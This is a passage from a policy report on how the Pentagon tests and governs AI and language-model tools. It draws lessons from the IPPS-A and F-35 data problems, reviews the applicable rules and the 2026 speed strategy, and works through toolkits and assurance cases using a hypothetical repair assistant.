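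The Army had warning of data problems in its personnel system, IPPS-A, years before they delayed its launch. In 2015 DOT&E found missing and incorrect entries in soldiers' records, including details of family and education, that an earlier version had taken from older personnel systems. The version meant for the whole Army later failed an acceptance test because of data problems, which moved the launch from December 2021 to September 2022, according to Army Times' *Army delays IPPS-A launch, delaying ‘21st century’ HR platform*. The U.S. Army's *Army to delay transition period ahead of IPPS-A Release 3* (2022) explains that the Army postponed the changeover again in August 2022, after soldiers had tried the system in a limited user test.

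Problems continued after the launch. The U.S. Army's *Army Urges Soldiers to Check Records in New HR System* describes incomplete data and glitches that could affect promotions, duty status and assignments. Officials asked soldiers to check their records, but a month after the launch only 486,000 of the 1.1 million had logged in.

The user test continued until February 2024, more than a year after the launch. DOT&E's *Integrated Personnel and Pay System* report for 2024 says many users found the data unreliable. Critical connections that imported data for assignments, hiring and promotions were less accurate than required, so staff needed workarounds. Error messages used terms that were not standard in the Army. Users submitted new high-priority help requests at about the same rate from May 2023 until data collection ended.

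From January to March 2023, just after the launch, the system was available 98% of the time and met all but one of its reliability requirements. The exception was the average time between failures, which was about 194 hours against a required 672. Many users distrusted the data despite the system's high availability, a measure the department also cites for GenAI.mil.

The Army fixed much of this. In a follow-up test that ended in 2025, testers found that users no longer needed most of the workarounds, and DOT&E judged the system effective for most of its personnel tasks in its next report. The connections still had intermittent problems, though their estimated effect on operations was small. Testers could not fully evaluate the talent-management functions because the active-duty Army had not finished moving to them.

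Even so, 4,000 to 5,000 requests for help with problems affecting pay were open at any time from February 2024 to May 2025. If each concerned a different soldier, they affected about 0.4% of the force. Because the number stayed steady, new problems were probably arriving about as fast as staff resolved old ones. DOT&E ended its oversight in July 2025 because testing for the formal acquisition decisions was complete, but it recommended that the Army continue operational tests, with realistic connections to other systems, until the payroll function is fully released.

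### Which causes carry over

These cases are well documented because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often military software fails, but they show that repeatable output can still be wrong. Thinking Machines Lab got a language model to give 1,000 identical answers, but if such a model read an incorrect parts record, it could give the same wrong answer every time.

Bad records are still common. GAO's *F-35 Program* (November 2026) finds that the department's property records for about 26 million F-35 parts are outdated, inaccurate and incomplete. These records are separate from the parts records in ALIS. Cook (2026), in *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*, reports that about 17,000 parts were missing from the department's property system. The contractors usually had their own records of these parts, but those may be wrong too. An ordering agent that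 searched only the department's system would not find the 17,000 parts and might order more.

A language-model tool may also make gaps in the records harder to see. When ALIS could not find a record, it raised an alarm, which was often a nuisance but at least alerted the mechanic that something was missing. A language model given an incomplete repair history can write a fluent summary without mentioning the gap. Some events are never recorded at all. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, and DOT&E notes that ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have underreported them. A tool that summarized an aircraft's reliability from ALIS data would therefore omit many of the resets, even if its retrieval worked perfectly.

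Language models can read free-text notes that a rule-based program can't use, so they might spot that a mechanic's note contradicts the parts record, which would be valuable in a system with conflicting databases. But the model usually can't tell from the text alone which is right, so somebody may have to inspect the part. Testers can measure how well a tool spots such conflicts by planting known errors and gaps in a copy of real records. Testing on clean records would miss the problem that took up so much of F-35 units' time.

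The lack of a standard is also a problem for language-model tools. Like a new version of ALIS that loads screens faster, a new model version may score better than the last one without being good enough for brake repairs. Squadrons got used to overriding ALIS, and users who see many unnecessary warnings from a language-model tool may likewise learn to ignore them. Asking users to catch errors is a weak substitute for correcting them, as the Army found when fewer than half its soldiers logged in.

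The lesson of ECSS applies less to a small tool such as a drafting assistant, which an office can adopt without first replacing 200 systems and can stop using if it doesn't like it. It applies more to agents that work across many old systems, because someone still has to decide how the offices involved should do the work and whose records are authoritative. The users who built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil probably wrote down few such requirements.

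### Which protections do not

When conventional code is at fault, an engineer can usually repeat the steps that caused the problem, find the faulty instructions and change them. The contractor listed about 29,000 deficiencies in ALIS and had closed roughly 24,000 of them. In the follow-up test of IPPS-A, testers similarly returned to known problems and checked whether the workarounds were still needed.

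A language model's faults are harder to reproduce than those of earlier systems, and fixing one answer can make others worse. One correct answer after a fix is not enough for a tester to close the deficiency. The entry has to record how often the fault occurred before and after the fix, and over how many runs and wordings of the prompt.

These advantages of conventional software help only if people use them. In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on new software for the F-35 aircraft, rather than for ALIS. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The contractor had planned three iterations of the software and needed at least 13.

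Those advantages never extended to the data. An engineer can fix a faulty rule for every aircraft or soldier at once, but a missing parts record or a wrong promotion date often needs its own correction. An office that uses a language model with such records still has to correct them, and when an answer is wrong, it must first find out whether the error came from the record or the model.

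## Which test rules apply to a language-model tool

Suppose a program manager wants to give a depot's mechanics an assistant that uses a truck's repair manual to answer their questions. The Pentagon has a binding manual and a separate guidebook on testing AI, as well as rules on computer security. A White House memo covers AI across the government, and a new law requires assessments of the Pentagon's larger AI systems. Most of these either don't apply to the assistant or don't require anyone to measure how often its answers are wrong.

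### The operational-testing manual

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as photographs of parts labeled "cracked" or "sound". Program managers and testers must keep four sets of data:

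| Dataset | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model its task | Nobody may use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | It comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic use, including on unfamiliar and faulty inputs | Testers keep it from the developers, and it repeats nothing from the other sets |

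Keeping test data separate matters because a model can do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. For the repair assistant, an independent test set might contain mechanics' real questions, misspellings included, and some questions about a truck variant the manual doesn't cover.

The measures include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct. The other two are:

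precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In a hypothetical test, a tool checks 100 bids for a required certificate, which 20 of them lack. It flags 25 bids, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 18/25, or 72%, its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its accuracy is 91%. A tool that flagged nothing would still be 80% accurate, so testers also need precision and recall.

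These measures suit yes-or-no judgments. To use them on a summary of a bid, testers would first have to break the summary into statements that can each be marked right or wrong. Other measures in the manual are easier to apply, such as how often a system does something nobody asked it to do and whether users notice and react to unexpected behavior.

Paragraph 1.1.b, however, excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "other advanced types of AI" from the manual. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature. Another paragraph still requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which occur mainly in the excluded models.

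The exclusion was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list that included changes up to July, showed no change to the manual since December 2024. Only one later manual had appeared in the same testing series, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), and it covers cyber testing.

The manual excludes generative AI, but the manual's parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), still covers operational testing of all systems and services that the department buys through its formal acquisition system. If the repair assistant is part of an acquisition program, the program's manager has to arrange a test but has no official procedure for deciding what to measure.

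The manager could choose to follow the manual, but not all of it. Under the manual, testers should get the training data and the model's technical specifications, and help write contracts that secure access to its trained parameters. Google and OpenAI do not publish these for the models on GenAI.mil. Without the training data, testers can't rule out that some of their questions were in it. They can write new questions, but testing through a supplier's service sends those questions to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier to keep them or train on them.

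### The developmental-testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook is advice for government test teams and does not bind a program manager. It leaves generative AI mostly to later releases, but some of its general advice is still useful for the repair assistant. It recommends bringing testers in early, while the design can still change, and checking that each requirement can be tested in practice as well as in principle. "The assistant shall give accurate answers" would fail that check because it doesn't define an accurate answer or set a limit on wrong ones.

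Public listings show no later release by mid-2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* had an entry for the guidebook in February 2025 but none for a second edition by June 2026. In April, the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page reported no new updates. The Department of Defense (2026) has added a guidebook on autonomous systems, dated September 2025, but it is a companion volume, not the promised expansion.

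### Why most office tools bypass these rules

Both the manual and its parent instruction apply to systems that the department acquires through the Defense Acquisition System, its formal process for running programs. An office that subscribes to a commercial tool may have no program, no test agency and no decision authority waiting for test results. A supervisor who builds an award-writing assistant on GenAI.mil buys nothing, so there is no acquisition decision for a test to inform. The same is true of the 100,000 agents that users have built there.

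Which rules apply also depends on the size of the program. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews test plans only for programs on an oversight list, and the under secretary for research and engineering approves developmental test strategies only for certain large programs. The Army's personnel system was big enough that the Pentagon's testers scrutinized it for years. A drafting assistant that costs a few dollars per user would normally get no such scrutiny, even if it influenced as many promotions as the Army's system.

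A language-model tool that does become a formal program may still fit the acquisition process badly. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examine the department's software pathway and ask whether acquisition processes can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models.

Every tool on a government network needs to run under an authorization to operate, which makes this the main approval for most office tools. The authorization covers only security, so an assistant that gives the wrong torque for one bolt in ten could still receive it. An assistant built inside GenAI.mil runs on a platform that already has an authorization, so it may not get its own security review.

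Most recent additions to the rules also concern security or the supplier. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a requirement for an AI security policy and a report on threats by August 31, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban, with case-by-case waivers, on AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A program manager therefore can't normally build the repair assistant on a Chinese model, even one that answers well.

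### The White House rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually known as M-25-21, bases its requirements on what an agency does with a tool, regardless of how the agency obtained it. The requirements cover generative AI. The memo treats accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate decision from authorizing the information system, so an authorization to operate doesn't count as accepting that risk.

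AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, access to employment, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. An agency must test such a use before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. An official then signs to accept the risk. The agency must also:

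- monitor the tool after deployment
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, again where appropriate.

The memo's testing requirement suits commercial language models better than the Pentagon's manual does. An agency without access to the model or its data can send the model questions and examine the answers, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. The memo doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of questions, so an agency could comply with a very weak test.

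Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular use, but only after a written risk assessment. The agency must then report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, review it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

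The memo applies to the military departments but not to AI in national security systems. The glossary entry *national security system*, from the federal standards institute NIST, excludes routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel applications from systems critical to military missions. The memo therefore covers much of the work in a depot or personnel office on the unclassified network. But the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies that exclusion only to the "critical to missions" category, so a system that handles classified information is still a national security system even if it does payroll. If the department moves a personnel tool from its unclassified network to its secret one, as it plans to do with the models on GenAI.mil, the memo's protections no longer apply.

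Whether a covered system is high-impact depends largely on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Decisions about pay, promotion and performance in federal employment are presumed to be high-impact, so a tool that ranks civilian employees for promotion plainly falls in that category. If a tool only drafts an evaluation that a supervisor then rewrites, an official could document that it isn't the principal basis for any decision. Human review alone doesn't remove a tool from the category. It is less clear whether the presumption applies to decisions about soldiers, because the memo refers to federal employment and doesn't mention military service, but the general definition could still cover them.

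The memo's list of presumed uses doesn't include repair advice or bid evaluation. An assistant that tells a mechanic how to fit a brake could still meet the definition through its effect on safety. A company that loses a bid might argue that the evaluation tool affected its access to a government program, while the agency could reply that a contract is not the kind of benefit the memo covers.

Outsiders can't easily see how the Pentagon has resolved such cases, because it doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) promised to identify risky uses and apply the required practices anyway, but that promise concerned M-24-10, which M-25-21 replaced. The department's chief AI officer, who can waive the requirements, also heads CDAO, the office that runs GenAI.mil.

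### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum that changed the priorities behind the Pentagon's rules. The Department of War (2026) now wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Hegseth listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove.

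The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those that don't come from an act of Congress. On that wording, it could waive Manual 5000.101 or a department procedure for authorizing software, but not the operational tests that the law requires for major weapon programs. It is less clear whether the board could waive M-25-21, which comes from the White House and has its own waiver process.

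The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that CDAO moved under the same under secretary in August 2025. Michael's office also oversees developmental testing. One official is thus responsible for spreading AI quickly, advising on how to test it, and overseeing the board that can waive the tests. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), CDAO official Andrew Mapes said the office had refocused on carrying out Hegseth's strategy.

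The memorandum also orders CDAO to align existing AI guidance with it. This could affect the operational-testing manual's requirement to evaluate systems against the department's five ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use. But the strategy doesn't cancel the principles, so testers still have a formal duty to consider them.

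### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to the memorandum, small teams should put tools in users' hands, collect feedback within days and improve the tools faster than an adversary can adapt. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth described barriers in testing and authorization as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

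There is a good case for speed in office work too, although the argument about race and victory has little to do with job descriptions. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, six months of testing keeps the worse model in use for that time. Someone can usually correct a bad draft before it does any harm. Users may also discover faults that a small test team would miss.

But a newer model isn't necessarily better at a particular job. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in agents' capability had brought much smaller gains in reliability. And user feedback reveals only the errors that users notice. A mechanic will complain about an assistant that is slow or refuses to answer, but may never find out that a torque value it gave was wrong.

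*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 paper from George Washington University's law school, argues that the strategy makes oversight negotiable rather than a baseline. It also criticizes a contract clause that lets the department put models to "any lawful use", because the clause shifts risk management from the supplier to the government. This gives the department's contracting staff more work while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing their numbers. Its central objection is that the power to waive rules is growing as fewer people are available to judge when a waiver is safe.

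Jessica Tillipman, a professor at the law school, raised related concerns in an interview with Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*. Tillipman called 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building test frameworks, and noted that the memorandum doesn't mention compensating controls, the substitute safeguards an office might adopt when it gets a waiver. Tillipman also objected that the memorandum made "model objectivity" a main criterion for choosing models without defining it, and expects losing bidders to base protests on that criterion. The memorandum gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity, but a benchmark for ideological slant would not measure whether a model reads repair manuals correctly.

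The department has not explained how it would know it had moved too fast. The memorandum calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on the last two. Usage is a poor substitute for an error rate, since people may use a convenient tool heavily without noticing its mistakes. The memorandum also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, although M-25-21 requires this for high-impact AI.

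The critics' case is weaker for office tools than for weapons. The Pentagon's AI testing manual already excluded generative AI, and an authorization to operate never measured correctness, so waiving either would remove little protection against wrong answers. Nobody has set a testing baseline for most office tools, a problem that comes before Tillipman's question of which baselines will survive the pressure for speed. A short, mandatory test on the actual task might help more than restoring the old procedures, and it need not take longer than 30 days.

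The 30-day target has been hard to meet for a product new to the department. The security work on ChatGPT took about six months. Updates to models already on the portal should be quicker, but the target would put the most pressure on testers there, because each update can change answers an office had already checked.

### Section 1533 and the June 2026 memorandum

Congress has ordered a more general solution in Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The section requires a team under the head of CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must contain performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. It must also let the department reuse other agencies' assessments. The section doesn't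 exclude generative AI, and the board can't waive it because it is a statute.

| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose the organizations that will lead on each area of use |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

By early December 2026, only the first deadline had passed. The department has to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step but doesn't have to publish anything at that stage, so outsiders may not learn promptly whether it is on schedule. If the department meets the remaining dates, the framework will arrive about 18 months after GenAI.mil opened. New models come out every few months, so some of those the team assesses in 2027 may be out of use before it finishes.

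A major system must have at least 500 users a year and support military operations or functions such as business operations, personnel management and administration. It must also be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users and probably meets the other conditions. A repair assistant with 300 users at one depot would not qualify by itself.

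The rules are less clear for an assistant inside GenAI.mil. If the department treats the whole portal as one system, it could comply by testing the underlying models on general tasks, without testing the repair assistant on questions about trucks. The risk-based assessment levels could prevent this if the team applies them to individual uses, and the law requires a process for reviewing and approving uses.

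Independence is another weak point. The head of CDAO leads the team and is the designated lead for AI in business systems, so the office that runs GenAI.mil will have a large part in setting the standard for it. The section does not require an outside assessor.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, adds requirements for national security systems, which M-25-21 leaves out. AI in these systems must be reliable and robust, and agencies must test both its functionality and its security. Suppliers may not materially change a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This restriction could help testers a great deal, since they can't recheck a tool after a change they don't know about.

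The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review. Neither document appears to have been public by early December, although the test methods may be complete, since officials have to publish them only "where appropriate". If the new policy follows M-25-21 closely, as the memorandum recommends, a personnel tool might keep similar protections when it moves to the secret network.

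### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its main requirements for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, issued in November 2024. The directive applies to AI across British defence, including systems other than weapons. It covers a system's whole life and connects building and checking the system to the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Each major defence organization must have a senior officer responsible for putting those principles into practice.

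A British team that wanted a repair assistant would begin with one directive, JSP 936, and assess how risky the use was. An American program manager first has to establish whether the tool belongs to an acquisition program, whether its model is generative and whether its network is classified. The British approach makes it less likely that no rules will cover a tool, but JSP 936 doesn't set a limit on wrong torque values, so the team would still have to set one and show that the assistant meets it.

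## From checklists to an argued case: responsible-AI toolkits and assurance cases

The rules rarely specify what to measure, so the team behind a repair assistant has to decide for itself. CDAO has published some voluntary aids, including four frameworks for planning tests and two toolkits built around long questionnaires. These aids can help a team think of what might go wrong, but a team can answer many of the questions without testing anything. In 2025, staff from CDAO and two research organizations proposed a more demanding method, the assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

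### How the Responsible AI Toolkit works

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* consists of a questionnaire and a list of software tools that help teams answer it. The questions cover a project from the first idea to daily use. Labels on each question show which roles it concerns, such as program manager, model developer, tester or privacy specialist, and who is responsible for the answer. One person can fill several roles, and the department expects some users to be "teams of one". A team can start at any stage, but the department recommends starting at the beginning and returning to the questions later.

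The questionnaire, SHIELD, takes its name from the initials of its six steps. A team with a repair assistant might go through them like this:

1. **Set foundations.** The team finds out which laws and policies apply and writes "statements of concern", short notes on risks or opportunities. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, each should include an estimated impact and likelihood. One might read, "The assistant may quote a superseded manual. Impact high, likelihood medium."
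2. **Hone operationalizations.** The team decides how to measure each concern.
3. **Improve and innovate.** It tries remedies, such as deleting old manuals from the document collection.
4. **Evaluate progress.** It measures whether the remedies worked.
5. **Log for traceability.** It checks that its records are complete.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** It watches for worse performance once mechanics are using the assistant.

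Some questions are "gates", which the team should deal with before moving to the next stage. The toolkit often leaves the project to define what passing a gate means, including the measures and thresholds, on the grounds that the project's own people know the work best. The department promised that later versions would suggest benchmarks for common uses and specify who is accountable for each gate.

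At the end, the team can export its answers as a PDF. According to instructions from the U.S. Department of Defense, the web app doesn't store the answers, so CDAO can't use it to see which projects finished the questionnaire or what they answered. The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority, but the department suggests the PDF could help a project through a legal review or an application for an authorization to operate.

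### The generative-AI version

In December 2024, CDAO released a second version of the toolkit for generative AI. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) explains that the toolkit puts into practice an earlier memorandum on how the department's components should govern generative AI and deal with its risks proactively. It is intended for people who lead generative-AI projects. It has the original's structure and much of its content, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools.

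One addition is a guide that helps users decide, before they start, whether generative AI suits the job. This could save a lot of testing. A depot that wants to reorder parts when stock runs low doesn't need a language model, because a few lines of ordinary code will do it and testers already know how to check them.

It is unclear whether anyone still uses either toolkit. The January 2026 strategy ordered CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the strategy's push for speed, and CDAO does not appear to have announced what that means for the toolkits. In July 2026 CDAO's website still carried the announcements of the original toolkit (*Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023) and the generative-AI version, but this does not show that anyone was using them. Because the toolkits were always voluntary, offices could stop using them without anyone canceling them.

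### The four test frameworks

CDAO also published four frameworks that help testers plan what to examine. CDAO (2024) described them as a first step toward more detailed guidance. The U.S. Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook has a section on them, and CDAO's web page *Testing and Evaluation* still linked to all four in July 2026. CDAO wrote them for AI in general, but a team could apply them to the repair assistant as follows.

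| Framework | What it covers | Possible tests of the repair assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model, its data and algorithms, including bias, resilience and drift (changes in performance over time) | Ask a fixed set of repair questions, with rewordings and misspellings, and repeat them every month |
| Systems integration | Whether the model works reliably and securely with the rest of the system | Check that the search finds the right page and that the maintenance record supplies the right truck variant |
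| Human-systems integration | Users' trust, mental workload and understanding of the AI | Plant wrong torque values in some answers on a training truck and count how many the mechanics notice |
| Operational | Performance in realistic missions, including against realistic adversaries | Have mechanics repair trucks over the depot's own network, some with the assistant and some with only the manual |

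The depot can follow only part of the model framework because it lacks the commercial model's training data. The human-systems tests may matter more than they do for conventional software, because mechanics must decide when to believe the assistant. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation on lessons from its own testing, makes the same point about generative AI and advises testers to evaluate the person and the AI as a unit.

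The operational comparison would also show whether the assistant is worth having. Suppose it answers 97% of questions correctly, and mechanics with only the manual make mistakes on 1% of repairs. These figures can't be compared directly because mechanics may catch some of the wrong answers, so the depot would need to compare finished repairs done with and without the assistant.

### What a "yes" is worth

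In *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024), Johnson, who was the toolkit's chief architect, and Hanna present assurance as the value of responsible AI. But a completed questionnaire mainly shows that someone has considered the questions.

For example, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes the question, "Is there a process for system rollback and/or stoppage?" Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update causes trouble. The repair assistant's team could truthfully answer "yes" because its project plan has a paragraph about restoring the previous version, even if nobody had ever tried it. The process might then fail when it was needed because the supplier had withdrawn the old model or nobody had saved the old search settings.

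A drill would provide evidence for the answer. The team installs an update on a test copy, pretends to find a fault, and times how long it takes to restore the old version. It then repeats questions it asked before the update and checks that the success rate has returned to its earlier level. The team records the versions, the time, the results and the name of the person who can order a rollback. If the drill took two days, the depot can decide whether it could manage without the assistant for that long.

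Other questions on the same list are harder to answer in a word, such as how the team will measure error rates, which failures it expects, and whether it would rather have false alarms or missed errors. A team that takes these questions seriously will probably build a better tool, but its answers are still plans. The "evaluate progress" step does call for measurements, though a team that sets its own benchmark can set it low enough to pass.

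In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a checklist in which each answer leads to a recommended test. For example, if a program has set limits on the conditions its hardware can handle, testers test up to those limits; otherwise, they test until the hardware fails. This checklist is more useful than one that only records a "yes", because the answers change what the testers do.

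Their checklist is weak, however, on whether a program can replace its model, an item much like the rollback question. A program that answers "no" has to demonstrate retraining and redeployment during live testing, but for one that answers "yes", an expert only examines the written procedure. Programs that answer "yes" should have to give a demonstration too. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki, who work for the research nonprofit MITRE, were still looking for partners to try out the approach.

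### Help for teams without test experts

The best defense of the toolkits is that most teams would otherwise have nothing. In a fact sheet on an earlier version of this work, CDAO (2022) said that people who understood AI, ethics and testing were scarce. It wanted ordinary staff to draft defensible evaluation plans so the few experts could spend their time reviewing and improving them. According to CDAO's presentation on testing, the goal of its guidance is to get testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar from a Pentagon information center, describes checklists as prompts that build "muscle memory" for assessing risk.

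This argument is reasonable, especially for GenAI.mil. A supervisor who builds an award-writing assistant in an afternoon is unlikely to think of rollback, stale data or error rates unless reminded. A mediocre plan is better than none, and test agencies can't review every such tool.

But the argument depends on an expert reading the draft. In a team of one, the same person may have built the tool, answered the questions and opened the gates, and the toolkit doesn't require anyone else to check the draft. The figure of 80% to 90% is also only an aspiration, and CDAO's presentation doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. The missing part may well be the hardest, such as deciding how many wrong torque values are too many.

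At the time of the presentation, CDAO's program of shared testing tools concentrated on models that classify images or find objects in them, so it would not have filled that gap for language models.

### Claims-based assurance

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) want developers to argue for their answers. Five of the seven authors worked at CDAO, one at MITRE and one at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They worry about separate reviews, each with its own checklist and vocabulary. In their example, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. The robot passes both reviews, though neither considers whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

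Something similar could happen to the repair assistant. Security staff might confirm that nobody can tamper with its manuals, and testers might confirm that its answers match them. If nobody checks whether the manuals are up to date, the assistant could pass both reviews and still give mechanics the wrong torque setting.

An assurance case has a claim, evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Kapusta and colleagues give every system the same top-level claim, which is that it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims that they can check. They can reuse existing test reports, security documents and ethics reviews, but have to show which claim each one supports. The security work on ChatGPT, for instance, could support a claim that outsiders can't read the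 depot's questions.

The work has three phases:

- **Prepare.** The developers describe the system, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse. They define the claims, choose the kinds of evidence they need and write down who will review the case.
- **Establish.** They test, fix and retest the system, adding the results to the case as they go. The phase ends only when the reviewers accept the case for the top-level claim.
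- **Maintain.** They monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when they discover unexpected risks.

The framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate, prescribe test methods or assign roles. Developers set the criteria by which others will judge their system, so they could make them too lenient, as they could with the toolkit's gates. But a written case gives a reviewer more to object to than a bare "yes" does, because it presents the criteria, evidence and reasoning together.

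Kapusta and colleagues also argue that the framework would speed up fielding, because developers would know what reviewers want and wouldn't have to repeat tests for different offices. That is plausible, but they don't report a trial. They acknowledge that programs need more detail to apply the framework.

A team that wants its tool approved will naturally look for evidence in the tool's favor. To counter this, people who write assurance cases often list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. A defeater stays on the list until someone disproves it, fixes the problem or accepts the remaining risk. Kapusta and colleagues' process also requires developers to look for gaps and risks in each set of results, though they don't use the word "defeater".

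### A worked example: the current revision of the manual

Suppose the repair assistant's team claims that "the tool quotes the current revision of the manual". The toolkit also covers this with a question about whether data has become stale and how often it needs updating. A team could answer "no, and monthly" and go on to the next question.

In an assurance case, the team would first have to make the claim precise by specifying which trucks it covers and whether "current" means today or at the last monthly update. A usable version might be, "Whenever a mechanic at this depot asks about this truck, every instruction the assistant gives comes from the revision in force at that moment."

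The argument is that this will be true if the collection holds only the current revision, every instruction is quoted exactly from the collection, and the mechanic's device uses that same collection. Each condition needs its own evidence.

| Condition | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The collection holds the current revision and no older ones | A daily comparison with the official list of publications | The list is late, or an urgent safety message has changed a procedure before the next revision |
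| Every instruction is an exact quotation from the collection | Ordinary code compares each quotation with the manual and blocks any that differ | The model adds an old torque value outside the quotation, where the code doesn't look |
| The mechanic's device uses the same collection | A check of the version on a sample of devices, including some that have been offline | A mechanic prints an answer and uses it after the manual changes |

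The defeater in the second row is a real possibility, because the model may have been trained on an old edition. The team could address it by showing mechanics only the quotation. The assistant would be less helpful because it could no longer explain a step in plain words, but the claim would be much easier to defend.

The team should also test the whole assistant, in case the argument has missed something. Suppose the latest revision of the manual changed 2% of the procedures, including a torque that went from 120 to 135 newton-meters. A random sample of 200 questions would include about four on changed procedures, so an assistant that used only the old manual could get about 98% of the answers right. The team would learn much more by asking about the changed procedures, in many wordings, and counting how often the assistant gives the old instructions.

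The first condition is the weakest. Testers normally take their reference answers from the manual they have. If they and the assistant use the same outdated copy, the testers will expect the assistant's answer of 120 and give it a perfect score. More questions and more runs won't reveal the problem, and neither will the daily comparison if the official list is also out of date.

To strengthen it, someone outside the team could ask the office that publishes the manual for its latest changes, including urgent messages, and compare them with the collection. The team could also measure how long several past changes took to reach the assistant. If the longest delay was three days, the claim is false as written. The team can shorten the delay or narrow the claim, for example to say that the assistant quotes the revision in force on a date shown beside each answer. An official then has to decide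 whether mechanics may repair brakes from instructions that could be three days old, and what they should check first.

Even a sound case for this claim would leave other claims to argue, because the assistant could quote the current revision perfectly and still pick the procedure for the wrong truck or leave out a warning. A full case for brake repairs would take a lot of work, and nobody is going to write one for each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. For an assistant that drafts job descriptions, a page on the one or two most harmful errors may be enough. CDAO could also write the parts common to all GenAI.mil tools, such as the case for the platform's security, so that each office has to argue only about its own documents and task.

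## How many tests are enough: measuring a tool whose output varies

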